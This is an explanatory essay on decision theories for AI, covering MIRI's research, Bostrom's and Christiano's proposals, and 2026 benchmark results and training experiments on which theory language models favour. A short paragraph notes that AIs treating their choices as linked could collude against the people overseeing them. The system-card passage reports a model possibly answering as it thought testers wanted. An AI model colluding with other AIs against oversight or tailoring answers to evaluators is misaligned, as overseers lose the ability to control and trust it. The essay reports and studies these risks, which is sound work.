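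MIRI's researchers approached that problem in several ways. One was to study programs that read each other's code before playing a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. If the statement "both programs cooperate" were provable, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates, and both would cooperate. The formal system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement, and the programs cooperate even if their code is different.

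Proofs can also mislead an agent about its own choices. *Embedded Agency*, a 2018 series by MIRI's Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant about agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes a program that chooses between $5 and $10 by searching for proofs of what each choice would bring. It might prove "if I take the $10, I get nothing", and so take the $5. The statement is then true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false first half counts as true. Löb's theorem shows that the search can find such a proof.

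Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before proving or refuting them. It removes the need for an agent to be certain of everything its beliefs imply. But in a comment on MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), Demski wrote that it had so far yielded only something closer to EDT, which matches FDT in some problems but not in general. He said the problem of logical counterfactuals was serious enough to seem damning if another theory could avoid it, but he doubted that any could, because a program that follows CDT or EDT may also be able to prove what it is about to do.

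### Taking a loss with open eyes

Many philosophers would reject FDT even if it had a complete theory of logical counterfactuals, because it can recommend an act that the agent knows will leave her worse off. Schwarz imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and who will never be in such a position again. Under FDT, she should refuse if the blackmailer is good enough at predicting her. Schwarz finds this insane, because she is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. He concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

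MacAskill's example is more extreme. An agent must take one of two boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Left is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn her to death. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in Left only if it forecast that she would take Right. It left a note saying the bomb is there, and it errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She is the last person in the universe, so her choice can't affect her reputation. Under FDT she should take Left, because if her function returned "Left", the predictor would almost certainly have left the bomb out. MacAskill thinks that under any acceptable theory, an agent who is certain what each act will bring should choose the act with the best result.

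Demski replies that the odds are part of the decision problem. Someone who would take Left burns in one case in a trillion trillion, while someone who would take Right nearly always pays $100. Taking Left has the better average outcome unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. In his view, an agent who objects once she has seen the bomb is like a gambler who took excellent odds, lost, and now calls the bet irrational. But MacAskill's agent has already read the note, and a good average across other cases won't save her if she takes Left. This is the same dispute as the one over whether to pay Omega after the coin has landed tails.

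Another commenter pointed out that the predictor's simulation may also have seen a bomb. The agent then can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation, and if she is the simulation, choosing Left would protect the real person. A selfish human might still take Right, since only the real person can burn. UDT can't represent that kind of selfishness, but the commenter saw no reason to build it into an AI.

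FDT is harder to defend by its average results in Schwarz's case about having children. A man knows that a child would make his life miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man would probably never have existed, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So under FDT he should have a child. A defender answered that the case is inconsistent, since the father must have had the same reason, and the grandfather before him. Schwarz replied that he meant a father whose choice was only likely to match his son's, and that he could see no statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better in this case.

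### When two processes run the same function

MacAskill also argues that FDT often gives no definite advice, because there may be no fact about which function a physical process is running. He describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever a familiar one shows none, and the reverse. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign has its usual meaning, but the same function if it marks positive numbers in that country. The machines' physical workings don't determine which reading is right. If a predictor runs the agent's function only under one reading of its symbols, whether the agent should take one box under FDT depends on the reading.

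Many predictors don't run anything like the agent's function. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Its prediction then seems merely correlated with the agent's choice, so FDT would recommend taking two boxes, even though the appeal of taking one didn't seem to depend on how the predictor worked. MacAskill concludes that FDT is "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note".

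Demski accepts some of this. He isn't sure that taking one box is right against such a crude predictor, and he treats the harder cases as requirements that a future theory of logical counterfactuals should meet. He also thinks that people need facts about which computation is running for other purposes, such as deciding whether an organism is suffering. That need is a reason to hope for an account of what makes such facts true, but it doesn't tell us what the account would be.

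The objection is weaker when the same program runs twice on identical machines, because any sensible reading of the symbols applies to both runs. It is stronger when the AI faces a different program that models it roughly, or a person who has only read about it. In those cases, an AI running FDT could behave in ways its makers didn't foresee, because they and the AI might disagree about what counts as the same function.

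### What counts as doing better

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly on the grounds that its followers get more of what they want. Schwarz answers that this depends on how one compares them with followers of CDT. Among agents who have already received a blackmail demand, those who follow CDT do better, because they pay a little and avoid ruin. Over a lifetime, followers of FDT may do better because they receive fewer demands. Schwarz grants that selfish agents often do better over a lifetime under FDT, but he doesn't think this is the right test of a rational choice. He would instead build a CDT agent with different values. If it were proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in, blackmailers would leave it alone too. This resembles Bostrom's suggestion that an AI's values might make up for a faulty decision theory.

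No decision theory does best everywhere, since someone could always punish its followers for following it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim only that FDT seems to match or beat its rivals in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They admit they can't define fairness precisely. For example, if someone punishes everyone who acts as a particular FDT agent would, that agent always loses, even though the punishment depends only on behaviour. Demski offers a clearer standard, the expected utility of a policy according to the beliefs that define the problem. It is exact for one agent in a well-specified game, but it doesn't yet cover several agents or uncertainty about logic. Supporters of CDT also have no reason to accept it, because it builds in the refusal to update.

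MacAskill thinks the two sides are partly answering different questions, much as one-boxers and two-boxers do. CDT and EDT are accounts of which act is right, while much of the case for FDT concerns which procedure an agent should run. The dispute was still going on in June 2026, when the LessWrong post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* argued that decision theories concern rational choice and have nothing to do with how to program an AI. A commenter replied that the post settled the dispute by definition, and that a good number of leading philosophers now working in industry accept some form of FDT.

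Bostrom is asking what to build, so the relevant comparison for him is between whole decision procedures, whatever philosophers decide about single acts. But MacAskill argues that the best procedure for a real agent would depend on its surroundings and computing power, and would be much messier than CDT, EDT or FDT.

A decision procedure that helps an AI achieve more of its goals may be worse for the AI's makers. MacDermott and colleagues point out that some safety proposals rely on several AIs policing one another. AIs that treat their choices as linked could cooperate against the people overseeing them.

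### MIRI's purpose, and the end of the programme

Bensinger wrote in *Comment on decision theory* (2018) that MIRI's researchers studied decision theory because puzzles about counterfactuals, updating and coordination exposed gaps in the current understanding of good reasoning. They weren't trying to settle on a theory and install it. Someone who didn't know probability theory might, by trial and error, build a machine that reasons about probabilities, but would find it hard to predict which designs would work or to trace the cause of a failure. Bensinger also compared the work to discovering the law of gravity, since engineers need much more than that law to build a rocket but can plan far better if they know it.

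In a passage Bensinger quotes, Soares argues that an AI has to search for an action that makes the world score well, so its designers need to know what "if the AI system takes that action" means. The phrase means different things in CDT, EDT and FDT. On this account, the research could be useful even if no AI ever ran FDT, because it would help designers understand the systems they were building.

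MIRI's Agent Foundations team worked on decision theory, among other subjects. In December 2020 Soares wrote that a different line of MIRI research, a push begun in 2017, had "largely failed", and MIRI repeated this judgement in its 2024 strategy update. MIRI continued to support Agent Foundations on a smaller scale, but as AI advanced, Soares and Yudkowsky increasingly doubted that such theory would produce significant results in time. In 2024, replying to a post by Roko, a member of MIRI's staff described a shift towards communications and policy, with much less alignment research. The Agent Foundations team left at the end of June that year. Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" it. Garrabrant and others planned to continue as independent researchers.

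## Could an AI be left to find a better decision theory?

Later in the same chapter, Bostrom says he thinks the builders should mainly try to avoid catastrophe rather than perfect every design choice, because a superintelligence that starts out roughly right may correct the remaining errors itself. He expects this to work for epistemology, where evidence should even out most differences in priors.

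Decision theory worries Bostrom more. He still hopes that builders might directly specify a good enough theory. A superintelligence could switch to a new theory at any time, but if its first theory is wrong enough, it may see no reason to switch, or may see the reason too late. For example, an AI that gives in to blackmail would benefit from becoming one that refuses, but if it changes only after receiving a credible threat, it is too late to deter that blackmailer.

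### What a CDT agent would change about itself

Suppose an AI follows CDT and can rewrite its own code. On Monday it learns that it will face Newcomb's problem on Wednesday, and that the predictor will read its code on Tuesday. CDT recommends that the AI rewrite itself on Monday to take one box, just as it recommends signing a binding contract before the forecast.

Now suppose the predictor read the code on Sunday. Nothing the AI does on Monday can affect the forecast, so rewriting itself to take one box would only cost it the $1,000 in the open box. Under CDT, the AI should therefore rewrite itself to take one box if the predictor read its code after the rewrite, and both boxes if before.

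The blackmail case in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* shows how this could hurt the AI. A researcher has a virus that will do the agent great damage unless it pays him, and he will release the virus only if he is confident that the agent will pay. He has a copy of the agent's original code, and the agent can rewrite itself before he decides. A CDT agent won't make itself refuse, because nothing it does now can change what the researcher finds in the original code. By its reasoning, refusing would only mean suffering the damage if he releases the virus. An earlier chance to rewrite itself wouldn't help, because the agent can never change the code it started with. It never repairs the weakness, and anyone who kept an early copy of its code could keep exploiting it.

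The same reasoning applies to copies and to distant civilizations. Before it is copied, a CDT agent would gain by making itself stay silent in a prisoner's dilemma with its copies, because they would inherit the change. It would gain nothing by doing this once the copies exist, because the change wouldn't affect them. In Bostrom's example of trade between civilizations that can't affect each other, an AI that starts with CDT would never make itself willing to give, because changing itself could never affect what the other civilization does.

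EDT has a similar problem. In XOR blackmail, an EDT agent would modify itself to refuse payment if it could do so before the letter arrives. Once the letter has arrived, making that change would be evidence of termites, so the agent leaves itself unchanged and pays.

Yudkowsky and Soares count this against CDT, because they think the correct theory should endorse its own use. They report that some causal theorists, including the philosopher James Joyce, accept the result and hold that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time. On that view, the agent makes no mistake, because at each moment it does what will have the best effects from then on.

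That defence doesn't help someone deciding what to build. Even makers who accept CDT have a reason to give the AI a different theory. They choose the original code, and their choice affects what a blackmailer will later read in it, so under CDT they should build an AI that refuses to pay. The AI can't make the same change to itself afterwards. In this case, at least, Bostrom is right that a superintelligence could be stuck with a flaw its makers could have avoided.

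### Solving the problem first, or handing it over

The CDT agent changes its theory only when that theory recommends it. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has proposed a way for an AI to defer to human judgement from the start. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, he lets U(w) stand for how good he would judge a possible world *w* to be after an idealized process of reflection. A powerful AI should then choose the action *a* with the highest value of

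E(U(w) | do(a))

To use this formula, someone has to say what "do(a)" means and how likely each world is, which brings back the choice of decision theory. Christiano therefore replaces U(w) with U′(a), which is how good he would judge the *action* to be after the same reflection. The AI chooses the action with the highest value of

E(U′(a))

The reflection process would settle whether to judge actions by their effects, by what they are evidence for, or in some other way. Until the AI knew the result, it would act on its best guess.

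Suppose the AI faces Newcomb's problem and thinks there is a 60% chance that reflection would give one box a score of 10 and both boxes 0, and a 40% chance that it would give one box 0 and both boxes 1. The expected scores are 6 for one box and 0.4 for both, so the AI takes one box. This resembles the mixture of theories that Bostrom considered for D′, the interim theory, and a high score from an unlikely theory could still determine the choice. But unlike CDT and EDT, this approach would also give the AI a reason to look for the right theory, because investigating is itself an action and people who had thought hard about the question would presumably give it a high score.

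Christiano admits that this feels like a cheat, and that the AI would still have to solve the practical problem of predicting the results of its actions. But he argues that it would avoid the danger of committing too early to one philosophical account of that problem. He also considers the objection that the people reflecting would have to understand the consequences of every action. He replies that they need only be as wise as the AI, because a benefit that the AI can't anticipate couldn't guide its choice anyway.

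In MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue for solving the problem first, because they think it is risky to delegate a crucial task before understanding exactly what it is. For example, because people understand probability theory, they could ask a capable AI for better approximations to ideal probabilistic reasoning. Without that theory, they could only ask for "good ways to revise how confident you are", and it would be much harder to know whether they were asking for the right thing. Soares and Fallenstein would leave many other problems to early AI systems if people could trust the systems' research.

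Soares and Fallenstein also argue that an AI will fix some of its own weaknesses but not others. An AI engineer with poor computer vision has a reason to improve it, because better vision helps with almost any goal. The CDT agent facing blackmail has no such reason to repair its decision theory. They add that causal reasoning seems powerful enough to support an AI smarter than any human. If so, developers could build such an AI without fixing the flaw.

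The strongest argument on Christiano's side is that people also lack a settled decision theory and still act sensibly. He expects a capable AI to do any work they would do to find one at least as well. Christiano himself raises the strongest argument on MIRI's side. A real superintelligence probably won't score every possible action and pick the best. It will also have to decide what to think about, and its designers may need a simple principle, such as maximizing expected utility, to organize the whole system. Nobody knows whether maximizing E(U′(a)) could serve as that principle. If it can't, some other decision theory may govern the AI's thinking. Christiano considers this the best reason to study decision theory now, though he thinks the case is weaker than people often assume.

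Much therefore depends on whether an AI that could work out the right theory would also act on it. Bostrom makes a similar point about values when he warns that an AI could know exactly what its makers meant and not care. Knowing about decision theory is different from being disposed to follow a particular theory, and in 2026 researchers had tests of both.

### What models know about decision theory

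DTBench is a set of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-type problems, most of them written by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld. According to the research group Epoch AI, 407 of the questions have objectively correct answers, such as what CDT would recommend in a given case, and random guessing would get 40% of them right. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% correctly.

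Choosing between the theories is harder than applying them, because it means weighing arguments that no experiment or proof can settle. Cooper and colleagues test this too, by asking models to rate arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI risk and comparing the ratings with those of human experts. This test makes up 60% of their overall index, and DTBench and a consistency test make up the rest. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the index, and they estimate the highest achievable score is about 91. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024.

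One researcher rated nearly all of the arguments in the argument test, and others rated only some of them. A perfect score would show only that a model judges arguments as these experts do. This is less of a drawback for Bostrom's proposal, because he defines D, the theory to be found, by what the AI's makers would want after long thought. But the AI would have to predict the conclusions they would eventually reach, and the test measures agreement with what people think now.

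### Which theory models favour

DTBench has another 130 questions with no correct answers, which ask models what they would do or which view they accept. On these questions, more capable models tended to reject CDT's answers more often. The correlation between capability and rejecting CDT's answers is 0.8 across all developers, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. It is 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's.

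This might mean that better reasoners see what is wrong with CDT. But for Anthropic's flagship models, the lean away from CDT correlates just as closely with release date, so the cause could be anything that changed steadily from one model to the next. For example, newer models might have learned from more text from or influenced by LessWrong, where CDT is unpopular. The models might also all share the same bias, which the more capable ones apply more accurately. To check this, the researchers accounted for how well each model understood the particular scenario, and its general capability still helped to predict its answer.

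DTBench provides little evidence about whether models prefer EDT or FDT, because the two theories agree on most of its questions. When researchers asked which decision theory is correct, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT in 100 of 100 samples. Fable often added that it generally preferred the theories developed on LessWrong.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes how Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, reasons about these questions. Its accuracy and its agreement with EDT both rose when it had more computing power to think with, as they did for other Claude models. In DTBench's tests of recent models, the effect of extra thinking on attitudes was too noisy to be very informative.

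In 102 transcripts, Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them it concluded that FDT gives the same answer as EDT, and it chose that answer every time. In the other 12 it concluded that FDT gives the same answer as CDT and a different one from EDT, and it chose FDT's answer in 10. So it chose what it took to be FDT's answer in 100 of the 102 transcripts, though no expert had checked whether FDT gives that answer.

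In one of the transcripts, Mythos 5 faced XOR blackmail and refused to pay, as FDT recommends. But it also recognized the problem from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and noted that the expected answer was no. It may have been giving the answer it thought the testers wanted, and Anthropic says that awareness of being tested could have played some part.

Smaller, informal tests suggest that a model's stated theory doesn't reliably predict its answers. In one, Fable took both boxes in Newcomb's problem by default, contrary to FDT, and took one box only when prompted to ignore the consensus among philosophers. In another, a user asked seven models whether they would still take one box if the $1,000,000 became $1,001. With a 99% accurate predictor, taking one box is then worth about $991 and taking both is worth about $1,010, so EDT and FDT recommend taking both. DeepSeek V3.2 did this calculation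 and switched to both boxes, while Grok 4 got the same figures and still took one box.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar another player was to them, from 0% to 100%, and then had them play a prisoner's dilemma with that player. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, as one would expect if they treated similarity as evidence of what the other player would do. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at higher levels. Some models also cooperated much less when the prompt described the same information as a measure of difference. That change of wording wouldn't affect a model that consistently followed CDT or EDT.

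These are still answers to short prompts with little at stake, so they don't show what rule, if any, a model would follow when running a company or negotiating with another AI over several weeks.

### How training can change a model's view

Nobody appears to have chosen these leanings, and ordinary training might change them. Anthropic mentions an argument that reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well, may push models towards CDT. A 2026 experiment on Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 model shows how this could happen.

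The researchers gave Kimi a prisoner's dilemma against another instance of itself with the same prompt. In most versions, it received these points:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Kimi defects | 2 | 0 |

An EDT agent that expects its copy to match its choice will cooperate and earn 1 point instead of none. But the training compared individual answers. Kimi answered each prompt 16 times, and the researchers scored each answer by the average points it would earn against the other 15. They then reinforced answers that scored above the group's average and discouraged those below it.

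Suppose 12 of the 16 answers are to cooperate and 4 are to defect. Each cooperator faces 11 cooperators and 4 defectors, so it scores (11 × 1 − 4 × 1) / 15, or about 0.47. Each defector faces 12 cooperators and 3 defectors, so it scores (12 × 2 + 3 × 0) / 15 = 1.6. The average is 0.75, so the training discourages cooperating and reinforces defecting. The same thing happens for any mixture of answers, because any single answer would score higher by defecting if the others stayed the same, which is the comparison used in CDT. As training continues, Kimi defects more often and its average score falls towards zero, although it would score 1 every time if it always cooperated.

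None of the prompts mentioned decision theory or used words such as "prisoner" or "cooperate". But after 70 rounds of training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT when the researchers asked which decision theory was correct. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 of its answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way. Only 3 of those 24 questions were about a prisoner's dilemma with a copy, while 7 were about predictors and 8 were about choices involving several parties, so the change extended well beyond the game Kimi was trained on.

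Some of the change in the game itself could be reasonable even under EDT. Kimi's answers are partly random, so two instances don't always choose alike. If Kimi knew that it cooperated exactly 90% of the time, it would learn nothing more about the other instance's choice from its own. Cooperating would then be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points and defecting 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so EDT would also recommend defecting. With these payoffs, EDT favours cooperating only if Kimi is quite unsure how often it cooperates. But this wouldn't explain why Kimi also changed its answers about predictors.

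The researchers designed the experiment to produce the effect easily, and they think it very unlikely that companies will train their models on games so similar to this one. More realistic training with several AIs might push towards CDT much more weakly, though there could be far more of it. Further training might also easily reverse the effect. Nobody has a good estimate of how large the effect would be in practice.

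Even so, Kimi's view of which theory is correct changed without its encountering any new argument about decision theory. If rewards can cause such a change, leading models' preference for FDT is only weak evidence that FDT is right. Such changes would also be a problem for having an AI work out D, because training for some other purpose could affect the AI's judgement of which theory its makers would have wanted.
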